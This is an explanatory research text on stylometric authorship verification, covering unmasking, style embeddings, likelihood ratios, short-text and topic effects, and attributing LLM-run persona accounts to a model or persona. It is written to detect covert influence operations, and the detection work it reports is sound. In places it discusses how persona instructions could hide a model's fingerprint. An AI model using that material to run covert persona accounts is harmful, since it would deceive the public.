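In 2004, Moshe Koppel and Jonathan Schler introduced a different approach called unmasking, which measures how deep the differences between two texts go. Its best-known illustration uses Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables*. In *Measuring Differentiability* (2007), Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow trained classifiers to tell passages of the novel from the known works of Hawthorne, Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper. Every classifier was more than 98% accurate, including the one that compared the novel with Hawthorne's other works. Taken at face value, these results would mean that none of the three wrote the novel.

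But a handful of words did most of the work in separating Hawthorne's books. "He" is more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter* and "she" in *The House of the Seven Gables*, because of who the characters are. Unmasking removes such words and checks how much difference is left:

1. Cut both texts into chunks of at least 500 words and measure the rates of the 250 words most frequent in the two texts.
2. Train a classifier on part of the chunks and test how accurately it assigns the rest to the right text. Repeat with different parts held back and average the results.
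3. Remove the three words that point most strongly to one text and the three that point most strongly to the other.
4. Return to step 2, and record the accuracy each time.

As the most conspicuous differences between two texts are removed, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart drops sharply if one author wrote both, but slowly if two authors did, because many other differences remain. A second classifier, trained on accuracy curves from pairs of known authorship, then predicts whether the texts share an author.

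Koppel and colleagues tested this on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors, which gave 209 pairings of an author with a book. They correctly classified 19 of the 20 true pairings and 181 of the 189 false ones. For comparison, they tried a method that learns only from the suspected author's writing and draws a boundary around it. This method recognised 6 of the 20 true pairings and wrongly accepted 46 false ones.

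The books were very long, and the original method fails on short texts. *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to texts of about 4,000 words by drawing words at random to make 30 overlapping chunks of 700 words and averaging several runs. When the program was allowed to leave pairs undecided, it decided half of the 80 test pairs and never wrongly attributed a pair to one author, but it identified only 39% of the true matches.

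This version of unmasking does not depend on word order, so an investigator could pool an account's replies. Olejnik requested replies of about 50 words, so roughly 80 of them would add up to 4,000 words. But Bevendorff and colleagues tested the method on extracts from published books, and results may differ for pooled replies to 80 different people.

### Verification within one account

Intrinsic verification uses only the texts in question, with no comparison texts by other authors. The impostors method is not intrinsic because it needs such comparison texts to reach a verdict. Unmasking needs only the two disputed texts to decide a case, but its second classifier was trained beforehand on books by other people. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods*, distinguish unmasking from stricter methods that set even the decision threshold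 from the known author's own writing. These methods need several samples because a single text does not show how much its author's style varies.

Without texts by other authors, it is hard to set the threshold for deciding whether two texts share an author. Halvani and colleagues compared twelve methods on scientific texts, including two that used the same compression algorithm to measure similarity by how well a model of one text compresses another. The version that learned its threshold from labelled pairs got 36 of 48 cases right. The version that set its threshold from the known author's text got 25 right, and only because it classified 47 cases as "different author" and half the cases really were different.

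Investigators can use intrinsic verification to look for a change in a single account's style. An investigator with 400 posts could divide them into eight consecutive blocks of 50 and measure the Delta between every pair of the first four to find the account's ordinary range. If the later blocks lie well outside that range, the style has changed, perhaps because the owner sold the account, a colleague took over, or an operator switched to another model or rewrote the persona's instructions.

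Harmless changes can look like a change of author. In a study that Wang cites, the average distance between an author's phone tweets and computer tweets was about 1.4 times the distance among the phone tweets. Someone who started tweeting from a computer instead of a phone might therefore seem to have handed over the account. A change of topic, such as from football to politics, would also affect the measurements.

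The absence of a break is even less informative, because it could come from one person, a persona whose instructions never changed, or a press team with a strict style guide. Judging whether an account is too consistent requires comparing it with other accounts, so Olejnik's proposal cannot be purely intrinsic.

### Style embeddings

All the methods so far start from features a researcher chose. A style embedding is a vector from a neural network that learns which features help as it is trained to place texts by the same author close together. One widely used example is LUAR, which Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in 2021.

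The training material consists of writing labelled by author, such as the posts of many Reddit accounts. Two samples from one author form a positive pair, and samples from different authors form negative pairs. Training rewards the network for making the positive pair more similar than the negative ones, which is known as a contrastive objective. A common form is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

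Here s⁺ is the similarity between two samples by the same author, each s⁻ is the similarity between one of them and a sample by someone else, and τ is a constant that controls how much weight the most similar different-author pairs get. Suppose that τ is 0.1, the same-author pair has a similarity of 0.8, and two different-author pairs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. The fraction in brackets is then about 0.99, and the loss L is close to zero. If the similarity of the first different-author pair rises to 0.7, the fraction falls to 0.73 and the loss rises to about 0.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over many examples.

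An investigator can use the network on accounts that were not in the training data, because it does not learn a category for each author. The similarity score is the cosine between two accounts' vectors, and a threshold again turns the score into a decision.

One post may contain too little evidence of its author's style, so LUAR makes a single vector for a collection of posts. According to Wang, LUAR encodes excerpts of fixed length and combines them by attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each one. Twenty short replies may produce a different vector from one essay of the same total length. The vector also depends on which posts the investigator includes.

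Reducing a text to one vector can lose useful detail. Wang describes a 2026 experiment in which Kulumba and colleagues trained models from the same starting network on the same data. A model that averaged each text into a single vector had a recall of 0.12 among the top 20 results, while one that compared smaller pieces of the texts directly reached 0.50.

The training pairs also determine what the network can learn. If the two authors in a negative pair write about different subjects, the network can separate them by subject alone. Some researchers therefore take both texts in a negative pair from the same conversation, but LUAR does not.

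Neural methods do not always outperform methods that count n-grams, which are short sequences of items such as words or characters. *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022) compared eight methods on fifteen datasets. A traditional n-gram model performed best on five of the seven attribution datasets, with an average accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 66.7% for a method built on BERT, a neural language model. The BERT-based methods did best on verification and on the two attribution datasets with the most words per author.

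### The likelihood ratio

A similarity score of 0.8 means little to a court or a platform's moderators. Forensic analysts can convert it into a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

LR = P(evidence | same author) / P(evidence | different authors)

To estimate the likelihood ratio, an analyst needs scores from many pairs of texts whose authors are known. Suppose that 30% of same-author pairs and 3% of different-author pairs score around 0.8. The ratio is then 10, meaning that such a score is ten times as likely if one author wrote both texts.

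That is not a 10-to-1 chance that one author did. The probability of authorship also depends on how plausible the match was before anyone looked at the writing:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR

If other evidence had already put the odds at even, they become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the suspect was one of 1,001 equally likely accounts, the odds go from 1,000 to 1 against to 100 to 1 against, a probability of about 1%. The writing is equally strong evidence in both cases. An analyst who reports the ratio leaves the starting odds to whoever knows the other evidence, such as login records or the timing of posts.

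The ratio also depends on which "different authors" are compared. Two data-centre campaigners will write more alike than two random Reddit users, so a score that is rare among random pairs may be common among campaigners. An analyst who used random pairs would overstate the evidence that the texts share an author.

Researchers can use the log-likelihood-ratio cost to check whether a system's ratios are reliable. It penalises ratios that support the wrong conclusion, especially those that support it strongly. A perfect system would score 0, and one that always reported an uninformative ratio of 1 would score 1. Wang reports that Ghatpande and colleagues obtained their best result on Japanese blogs, 0.325, by combining a traditional system with an embedding. The two kinds of method evidently capture partly different information.

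### When the "author" is a model with a persona

These methods grew out of work on human writers, but Koppel and colleagues described the problem in 2007 in terms that also fit a machine. They wanted to know whether "a single generating process" had produced two sets of texts. For a persona account, that process could be the model alone or the model together with its instructions. Each method would need different material, and a match would mean different things:

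| Method | Input | Meaning of "same author" |
|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | An account's pooled replies, and samples from each candidate | Same model if the candidates are models; same persona if they are personas on one model |
| Impostors method | Replies from two accounts, and outsiders' posts on the same subjects | Depends on whether the outsiders are people or other personas |
| Unmasking | Several thousand words from each of two accounts | Same process beneath a few conspicuous differences |
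| Intrinsic verification | One account's posts in order of date | Same process throughout the account's history |
| Style embedding | A set of posts from each account | Same account holder, as in the training data |
| Likelihood ratio | A score from another method, and scores from pairs of known origin | Whatever the two competing explanations specify |

If the impostor texts in the impostors method were written by people, two personas run on one model might be closer to each other than to any impostor in most rounds because neither writes like a person. To test whether the personas share instructions, the investigator would have to use impostor texts written by the same model under other instructions.

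Unmasking could run into a similar difficulty. Instructions such as "write in short sentences and never use capitals" may change a few features a great deal and leave most of the model's style unchanged. Removing the strongest features would then remove the ones that mark the persona, and accuracy would collapse as it did for Hawthorne's two novels. Unmasking would correctly attribute the texts to the same model but miss the difference in persona.

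A style embedding's behavior is harder to predict. In its training data, different accounts nearly always meant different people, so little in its training would have taught it to distinguish two characters created by the same writer. It might place all of a model's personas close together, or it might separate them by the surface differences that their instructions create.

None of these methods tests directly for a shared operator, but computing a likelihood ratio requires the analyst to state the alternative hypothesis. For the same pair of accounts, the ratio might be 50 if the alternative is two human commenters, but close to 1 if it is two personas with different instructions on the same model. The writing would then be strong evidence against two human authors but wouldn't help the analyst decide whether the accounts share their instructions.

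## Why authorship methods weaken on short texts and changed topics

A single political reply contains little evidence of style. Olejnik asked for replies of about 300 characters, or roughly 50 words, and the rate of any stylistic feature measured over 50 words depends heavily on chance. A new subject causes a separate problem, because it changes which words appear even when the writer's habits stay the same.

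### How chance distorts a short reply

Take a writer for whom "the" makes up 5% of all words. A 50-word reply should contain two or three of them, but the number will vary from reply to reply. Treating each word as an independent draw gives the standard error of the measured rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the writer's true rate and n is the number of words. With p = 0.05 and n = 50, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. About 8% of the writer's replies would contain no "the", and about 10% would contain five or more, at least double the true rate. Over 100 replies, or 5,000 words, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. These figures are approximate because words in real text are not independent draws ("the" almost never follows "the").

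An error of 3.1 points is very large for Burrows's Delta. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of "the" across the collection was 10 per thousand words, or one percentage point, and Anna and Ben differed by 0.8 of a standard deviation. Two single replies by Anna would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, just by chance. A reply by Anna and a reply by Ben would also differ by about 3.5, so chance variation would hide the real difference between them. With 100 replies in each sample, two samples by Anna would differ by about 0.35 on average, while a sample by Anna and one by Ben would differ by about 0.8.

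Delta averages over many words, which cancels some of this noise. But most words are much rarer than "the" and are missing from nearly every 50-word reply, so adding them to the list does almost nothing to help compare two replies.

Sampling error also hides the uniformity that Olejnik's proposal relies on. Suppose a persona's underlying rate of "the" is always 5%, while a person's rate varies from post to post with a standard deviation of one percentage point. In 50-word replies, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points for the persona and 3.2 for the person. The person's variance would be only about 10% higher, which is roughly the standard error of a variance estimated from 200 posts. Even with 200 replies, an investigator would find it hard to tell the two apart on this feature alone, and would have to combine many features or find ones that vary more in people.

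### Experiments on short texts

Wang describes 2015 experiments in which Maciej Eder tested how many words a reliable attribution needs by drawing samples of different sizes from literary texts. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. Eder put the minimum at about 2,500 words for Latin prose and 5,000 for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian. By that standard, an investigator would need about 100 of Olejnik's replies from an account.

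In 2017 Shrestha and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the author of a tweet. With 50 candidates and 50 known tweets from each, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 1,000 known tweets from each of the 50, it was right 76% of the time. With 1,000 candidates and 200 known tweets from each, accuracy fell to about 37%. Having more of each candidate's writing can therefore partly make up for a short disputed text, though the network may have relied partly on users' favourite subjects.

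Tweets are also a different kind of writing from longer texts, so a tweet-length piece of an essay is not equivalent to a tweet. Schwartz and colleagues, cited by Wang, found that sentence length varies far less in tweets than in web prose, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 21.4 respectively. A test for excessive consistency would have to allow for the fact that a short format makes people's writing more uniform, at least on this measure.

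Halvani and colleagues tested the texts closest in length to a political reply. They collected chat logs of 550 sex offenders and built 660 test cases, half of which paired texts by the same person. With the full logs, which were thousands of characters long, the best of their twelve verification methods got 99% of cases right. They then retested the six methods that had scored above 90%, shortening the questioned text to 2,000, 1,000, 500 and finally 250 characters but leaving the known author's text at full length.

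At 250 characters, the best method, GLAD, a support vector machine trained on labelled pairs, classified 72.7% of cases correctly, down from 97%. COAV, which compares texts by compression, fell from 92% to 50.5% because it classified 653 of the 660 cases as "same author". Two other methods had the opposite problem and classified more than 90% of cases as "different author".

These collapses came largely from the thresholds. Halvani and colleagues had set them on long texts and deliberately left them unchanged, but the distances between texts shifted as the texts got shorter. GLAD and COAV still had similar AUCs at 250 characters, so COAV could rank the pairs about as well as GLAD even though its yes-or-no answers had become useless.

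Even 72.7% may be optimistic for two political accounts. Each case compared a short text with a long one, which is much easier than comparing two single replies. Halvani and colleagues also noticed that the chats shared a narrow vocabulary of abbreviations, smileys and obscene words, and suspected that this vocabulary accounted for many of the results.

### How a change of subject misleads

Content words such as "grid", "tariff" and "mortgage" identify what a text is about. A method that relies on them tends to find that two people writing on one subject are alike, and that one person writing on two subjects is two people:

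| | Texts on the same subject | Texts on different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | "Same author", correctly | "Different author", wrongly |
| Different authors | "Same author", wrongly | "Different author", correctly |

A method that identifies authors by their subject matter will do very well on a benchmark where each author sticks to one subject and no two authors share one, but worse than guessing if authors change subject and the other possible authors write about the same things.

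Halvani and colleagues built a test from those hard cases, using posts by 100 Reddit users collected into texts of about 7,000 characters. The same-author pairs came from unrelated forums, and the different-author pairs shared a topic. All twelve methods did about as well as guessing or worse. The best was right in 53% of the 60 test cases, and GLAD, which had coped best with short chats, was right in only 21. These texts were more than twenty times as long as the shortened chats, so extra length does not help if a method measures the wrong thing.

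Removing content words does not fully solve the problem, because grammar also changes with the subject. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek journalists who each wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the topic. One journalist wrote longer sentences than the other on culture but shorter ones on politics. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 measures that seemed unaffected by topic, a classifier could no longer identify the topic, but its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Style and topic could be separated in this small case, but only after checking each measure.

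Neural style embeddings can also rely on topic rather than style. In an experiment by Wegmann and colleagues that Wang reports, a model was trained on Reddit without control for topic. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58, not much better than chance, when they came from the same conversation. People arguing in the same thread are the natural comparison group for a suspicious account there.

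### Topic leakage and the HITS remedy

Researchers often try to rule out topic effects by training a method on some subjects and testing it on others, but this works only if the subjects really differ. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, give the example of training on texts about restaurants and testing on texts about cooking. This kind of overlap, called topic leakage, lets a method score well without measuring style.

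They studied the fan fiction used in the PAN competitions, where the "topic" is the story that a fan is borrowing from. A random split could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data. Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), keeps a smaller set of topics that are as unlike one another as possible:

1. Convert every text into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the vectors for each topic.
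2. Start with the topic that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. Give every remaining topic a leakage score, which is its mean similarity to the topics already chosen multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them.
4. Add the topic with the lowest score, and repeat from step 3 until the set is large enough.

Multiplying the mean similarity by the highest similarity penalizes a candidate topic that nearly duplicates one already chosen. If a candidate has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to three chosen topics, its mean is 0.5 and its score is 0.45. Another with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same mean but a score of 0.25, so HITS selects it over the first.

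Sawatphol and colleagues compared a HITS selection of 70 topics with five random selections of the same size. They tested five verification methods on them. One method, designed to rely on topic, counted all but the most frequent words. Its overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 on the random selections to 0.852 with HITS. The score of a method based on character n-grams barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.926. The ranking of the five methods was also more consistent across data splits with HITS, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the random selections.

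Researchers can test a new method by measuring how much accuracy it loses under HITS, since a method that loses a lot was probably relying on topic. But the topic-based method still scored 0.852 under HITS, which was meant to reduce the effect of topic. One reason may be that HITS separates training topics from test topics without controlling the topics within each test pair. Wang notes that in these competitions, texts by one author tended to be closer in topic than texts by different authors, which would help a topic-based method even on unfamiliar topics. Content words also reflect personal preference, such as "terrific" rather than "great", so style may account for some of the 0.852.

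HITS also requires topic labels and enough topics that many can be discarded. It no longer gave steadier rankings when Sawatphol and colleagues kept 100 topics. A study of replies about electricity prices may have only a few topics to choose from, and "energy", "inflation" and "data centres" overlap considerably.

### Masking the subject

Another approach is to hide the topic before comparing texts. *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) replaces nouns, names, adjectives, most verbs and numbers written as digits with symbols for their grammatical class. It keeps function words, contractions, punctuation and stock phrases such as "of course". With the symbols spelled out, "Therefore the new data centre will raise our bills" becomes "Therefore the ADJECTIVE NOUN NOUN will VERB our NOUN". This keeps the sentence's structure, but a comment about hospitals could produce the same result.

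Halvani and Graner tested six verification methods on seven collections of texts, from novels to Reddit posts. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the methods were more accurate with POSNoise, by up to 10 percentage points, than with an older technique that masks every word outside a list of very common ones.

Compared with unmasked text, masking lowered accuracy in more than half of the combinations. COAV's accuracy dropped from 90% to 82% on Wikipedia discussion pages, and all six methods were slightly less accurate on chat logs. Accuracy rose in some other combinations, including from 67% to 74% for the Unmasking method on fiction. On Reddit, masking changed no method's accuracy by more than two points.

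A drop in accuracy after masking is hard to interpret, because the masked words may have been misleading clues to the subject or real signs of the author's preferred vocabulary. Masking also doesn't remove the subject entirely. Halvani and Graner found that function words alone could sort BBC news stories into their five categories with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 20%.

Their Reddit results also help explain the failures of 2019. COAV scored 84% on the unmasked posts, up from 45% on the earlier Reddit test. In the newer collection, every text in a case came from a different forum, whether or not they shared an author, so topic similarity gave little information. In the earlier test, it pointed to the wrong answer. The newer collection also had far more training cases, so the difference in pairing may not explain the whole gap. Verification can evidently work across a change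 of subject if the wrong candidates are not all writing about the same thing, but candidates in political threads usually are.

Masking only some content words may work better. Wang reports a 2018 experiment on newspaper columnists in which masking proper nouns raised one method's accuracy across topics from 70% to 80%, while masking common nouns made little difference. For political replies, that would mean masking the names of politicians, parties and places before analysis. Masking more words would leave even less to measure in a 50-word reply.

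### Changes of genre, time and writing tools

Other things besides subject can change between one writer's texts. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) measured several of these changes separately. Their benchmark, AVShift, released in August 2026, contains more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website. The archive runs from 2004 to 2025, and many users had written stories, reviews of other people's stories, and posts in a general chat forum. To limit the influence of topic, the researchers drew same-author pairs from different works, reviews of different stories, or different forum threads.

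The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. A perfect method scores 1. Half of the text pairs in AVShift share an author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67.

| Change | Comparison | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | Training on stories or forum posts instead of reviews, then testing on reviews | About 0.2, from 0.89 |
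| Time | Reviews written 9 to 10 years apart instead of less than a year | 0.21, from 0.90 to 0.69 |
| Time | Stories or forum posts over the same gaps | About 0.08 |
| AI writing tools | Texts from 2023–2025 instead of earlier periods | No consistent loss |

The best method in the genre tests was Gemma 4 31B, a language model that Kiefer and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether two texts share an author. Its F1 score was 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts, which are the closest of the three genres to political replies. Training on a mixture of genres helped considerably. A model trained this way scored 0.77 on pairs of a review and a forum post, nearly as high as on pairs of forum posts.

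Much of that strength depended on plenty of training data. When Kiefer and colleagues set every text to 500 words and cut each dataset to 3,640 pairs, F1 scores on cross-genre pairs fell to 0.67 or 0.68, about what the program that always answers "same author" would get. We can't tell from F1 alone whether the methods were guessing, because a method that missed many true matches but made few false ones could get the same score. Gemma also lost its clear lead over a style embedding and a classifier using more than 4,000 countable features.

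Kiefer and colleagues then asked which features stay steady when an author changes genre. For each one they calculated

Stability = 1 − σ(within) / σ(between)

where σ(within) is how much the feature varies across one author's genres and σ(between) is how much it varies between authors. A negative score means that changing genre affects the feature more than changing author does. About 80% of features had positive scores across all three genres, but only 48% did between reviews and stories. Pairs of function words and repeated exclamation marks were among the steadiest. The best features for one change of genre were often not the best for another, so an investigator cannot rely on one fixed list.

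This matters for operations like "Bogus Bylines", which produced both articles and comments. Matching an article to a comment means comparing across genres, so an investigator would want examples of people who write both.

In the time tests, much of the decline came after the first year. A persona run for years on one model with the same instructions might not drift this way, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people and models change differently over time. The lack of drift would be a useful clue only for long-lived accounts whose operators never switched models.

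To look for an effect of AI writing tools, Kiefer and colleagues divided the archive into four periods, trained on three and tested on the fourth. The scores differed between periods but followed no trend. Forum posts were easiest to verify in the AI period, with an F1 of 0.74. That does not show that AI help leaves a person's style intact, because nobody knows which of these texts were written with AI help, and fan fiction writers may be unusually reluctant to use it.

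AVShift also leaves out texts shorter than 50 words, which would exclude many of the replies Olejnik's personas wrote. Its forum posts average 173 words, more than three times that minimum.

### A fair test for political replies

Personas in an influence operation often stay on one theme. An account that posts only about electricity bills will keep using the same nouns, and probably similar sentences, whoever writes it. It will look unusually consistent compared with people who post about many topics, partly because of its subject. But when an account starts with everyday posts, as the "Data Center Bandwagon" team planned, its later move to politics could look like a change of author.

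In a fair test, several personas would each write about the same set of unrelated subjects. Researchers could then compare replies by one persona in different threads with replies by different personas in the same thread. A method that measures style should rate the replies by one persona as more alike. Olejnik's experiment has this structure, since all eight personas answered all 180 threads.

Moving a persona to a new thread would not fully change the topic, because it can bring up its politics in any thread. Olejnik's far-right persona mentioned liberals in a thread about the chicken and the egg. A method might link its replies by that vocabulary alone. The test would therefore need some personas with the same politics but different style instructions, and a version of the replies with the political terms masked.

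Finding suitable people would be harder, because researchers can ask a model to write about anything, but someone who campaigns against a data centre may post about little else. Researchers would need campaigners who also comment on other topics, such as football or films, and these people may be less single-minded than the campaigners most easily mistaken for personas.

Researchers should test on accounts and subjects that do not appear in the training data, and they should measure how similar the subjects are, as HITS does, instead of relying on topic labels. They should also match the human and persona samples on reply length and time period. As a check, they can train a classifier on content words alone. If it separates personas from people nearly as well as the full method does, the full method's result is poor evidence of a difference in style.

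To test the claim that model-run accounts write too consistently, researchers would calculate the variance in each account's style among replies on one subject and then across subjects. Low variance in replies about electricity bills could simply reflect the narrow topic. It would be much better evidence of a machine if it persisted when the account turned to football, while human campaigners' writing changed.

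## Whether the style belongs to the persona or to the model

When an account writes about electricity bills and football in the same style, the cause could be the persona's instructions or the underlying model. Habits that come from the instructions might lead an investigator to other accounts with the same instructions, but those that come from the model will also match honest people who use it. Olejnik concluded that persona design explains behaviour better than the choice of model does, while a larger experiment from 2026 found that the model behind a single post could be identified far more reliably than the persona. The two studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

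### What the persona scores compare

To compare the four models, Olejnik averaged each persona's scores on each model, which gave 32 averages per mode, and calculated how much of the variance among them lay between models:

η² = SS(between models) / SS(total)

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for. It is 0 when all the models have the same average and 1 when the model accounts for all the variation. For persona fidelity and ideology adherence, it was never above 0.051.

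In the published averages for adherence in engagement mode, about 75% of the variance lies between personas, 2% lies between models, and the other 23% comes from particular pairings of persona and model. For example, Gemini Nano and Gemma scored 4.4 as the far-left, concise, motivational persona, while Qwen scored 3.6.

The judge scored each reply against its own persona's description, so a far-left reply and a far-right reply could both score 4.5. The variance in scores between personas shows that some personas are easier for models to play than others. If every model had played all eight personas perfectly, the persona would have explained none of the variance, even though the replies would have been politically opposed. Two models could also get the same score with quite different sentences.

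The model matters more on measures of form that don't depend on the persona description. Olejnik counted how many replies came within 20% of the requested 300 characters. In response mode, 24.8% of Gemini Nano's replies did, compared with 3.1% of Qwen's. In engagement mode, the share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen to 58.8% for Gemma.

Vocabulary differed less. Its Shannon entropy, which is higher when a writer spreads usage over more words, ranged from 8.36 to 8.85 bits across all models and modes, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 330 to 460 words. The differences between models were small but statistically detectable.

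### Rotating personas among models

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) designed an experiment that could separate the persona's influence on style from the model's. They built a simulated social network in which AI agents posted and commented freely, and took the personas from real agents on Moltbook. Each agent's system prompt contained a display name, a biography and up to five earlier posts by the original agent. Five open-weights models from different developers ran the agents. Each persona had one model within a run, but Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the assignments across 214 runs so that different models played the same persona.

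The runs produced 145,090 posts and comments. The researchers converted each one into a vector of counts of words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters, giving more weight to items that few texts contain. They trained one classifier to identify the model and another to identify the persona, and tested both on texts held back from training.

The first classifier identified the correct model for 92% of texts, compared with about 20% for random guessing among the five models. Its accuracy was still 90% when the test texts came from personas absent from the training data. The second classifier identified the correct persona out of 43 for 32.6% of texts. The last two columns below show how often a classifier could identify the persona when given only one model's texts, and some phrases that distinguish each model.

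| Model | Model identified | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified | Characteristic phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 34% | "merkle root", "audit trail" |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 94% | 51% | "stop trying", "just fancy" |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 87% | 22% | "let's build", "i'll draft" |
| Magistral Small | 88% | 85% | 43% | "alright listen", "neon lights" |
| GLM-4 32B | 85% | 84% | 31% | "beautifully captures", "resonates deeply" |

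The raw percentages understate the persona's effect on style, because picking one persona out of 43 is harder than picking one model out of five. The persona classifier's accuracy was 14 times the chance rate, compared with between four and five times for the model classifier. A model with a recognisable style can also produce distinct personas. Gemma was one of the two easiest models to recognise, and its personas were the easiest to tell apart.

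Roytburg and Ippolito then averaged the vectors for each pairing of a model with a persona and found which other pairing was most similar. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model with a different persona, compared with about 20% expected if the model made no difference.

However, this result does not show that the model influences style more than the persona does. If every persona ran on every model, each persona-model pairing could match 42 others with the same model but only four with the same persona. If sharing a model and sharing a persona made texts equally similar, and all other pairings were less similar, the closest match would still share the model about 91% of the time, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

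### How much of the fingerprint is subject matter

Some phrases in the table reflect topic rather than style. For example, gpt-oss mentioned Merkle roots, a kind of checksum used in blockchains, much more than the other models did. Roytburg and Ippolito accept that this model's phrases are partly about topic. Their word counts also left out common function words, which stylometry usually relies on, although the character runs would have picked up parts of them.

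Agents in the simulation chose their own subjects, whereas a covert account replies to posts that its operator has selected. A model's tendency to write about cryptography would be less visible in replies about electricity bills. GLM-4's frequent praise and Gemma's dismissiveness might still appear there, unless the persona's tone ruled them out.

Texts by one model may also have come from the same conversations. Agents run on gpt-oss commented on one another's posts 44% more often than random mixing would predict. The test with new personas kept characters separate but not conversations, so some of the 90% could be due to shared threads.

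The researchers also pooled all the posts by each agent in a run, which gave 4,509 samples, and repeated the classification with four kinds of vector to get a better idea of where each signal lies. The four include StyleDistance, which is a style embedding, and two semantic embeddings, which represent what a text means.

| Type of vector | Model identified | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified |
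|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| StyleDistance | 76% | 74% | 22% |
| Semantic, based on Gemma | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Semantic, MPNet | 72% | 66% | 76% |

The semantic embeddings were the best at identifying personas and the style embedding was by far the worst, so personas differed mostly in what they wrote about. The style embedding still did about ten times better than guessing, which suggests that a persona affects style a little. When identifying models, the style embedding lost very little accuracy on new personas, as expected if a model's style changes little between personas. But the Gemma-based semantic embedding recognised models just as well, so the differences between models' posts were not purely stylistic.

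These personas were easy to tell apart by subject because each had distinct interests. One specialised in security audits, for example, and another in the economics of AI agents. Subject would help a classifier much less if the personas were invented citizens who all complained about electricity bills.

The other agents in the simulation also reacted to the difference between models. When four models shared a network, the model behind an agent explained 31.7% of the variance in how many comments its posts attracted, and the persona explained 5.6%. Posts by gpt-oss were the most popular with every model. After Roytburg and Ippolito controlled for an agent's vocabulary and the length of its posts, the model explained almost nothing more, so the agents were evidently responding to the writing itself. Human readers might have different preferences.

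### Longer texts on political subjects

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. For some topics, they gave the model a neutral, left-leaning or conservative editorial persona, then compared articles the same model had written on the same subject as different personas.

The content changed as instructed. In articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative one. In articles on ancient Babylon, the differences in contested political vocabulary were not significant. Models also differed in how much a persona changed an article's structure. GPT-5-mini wrote almost entirely new section headings for each persona, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly reused the same ones.

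Function words hardly changed between personas. Saeed and Razniewski counted 100 of them in each article and found a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 between the counts for two personas. They interpret this as the model's stylistic fingerprint persisting when the persona changes.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On plain word counts, almost any two English texts have a cosine close to 1, because "the", "of" and "and" dominate the counts whoever the writer is. Anna and Ben, the invented authors in the earlier example of Burrows's Delta, have a cosine of 0.998 on their raw rates but −0.94 on their z-scores. To show that function words identify the model, the researchers would need to find clearly lower cosines between articles by different models. The personas also required only a change of emphasis, so there was little reason for the grammar to change. The articles averaged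 roughly 600 to 1,100 words, at least twelve times the length of the replies in Olejnik's study.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested whether a classifier could tell which model wrote a political analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements on subjects such as the minimum wage and gun control, repeating each analysis five times. Texts by Qwen and Llama models formed a fifth class, "unknown". Dietrich trained T5, a small language model, to classify the texts and measured its macro F1, the average of the five classes' F1 scores.

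Topic leakage was a risk because a model's five analyses of the same statement closely resemble one another. Dietrich therefore compared two ways of splitting the data. The macro F1 was 0.996 when analyses of the same statement could appear in both training and test data, and 0.991 when they could not. On 24 new statements it was 0.978. With only about 220 training texts, the gap between the two splits was larger (0.941 and 0.866), so the classifier seems to have relied partly on repeated content until it had enough examples to learn the models' styles.

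All the models worked from the same analytical instructions, so the study shows that fingerprints survive a change of political subject, but it cannot show whether they survive a change of persona. Claude's analyses were typically 2,000 to 2,400 characters long, about seven or eight times the length Olejnik asked for. A persona would probably also remove some of the clues. GPT-5.2 repeated the phrase "not verifiable as stated" and Claude used headings, both of which are unlikely in a sarcastic Reddit comment.

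A stricter test would hold back both personas and subjects from training. Olejnik's replies would allow this, because every model played every persona in every thread. A classifier could learn to recognise the models from six personas in half of the threads, then be tested on the other two personas in the other half.

### Prompting a model to imitate a real person

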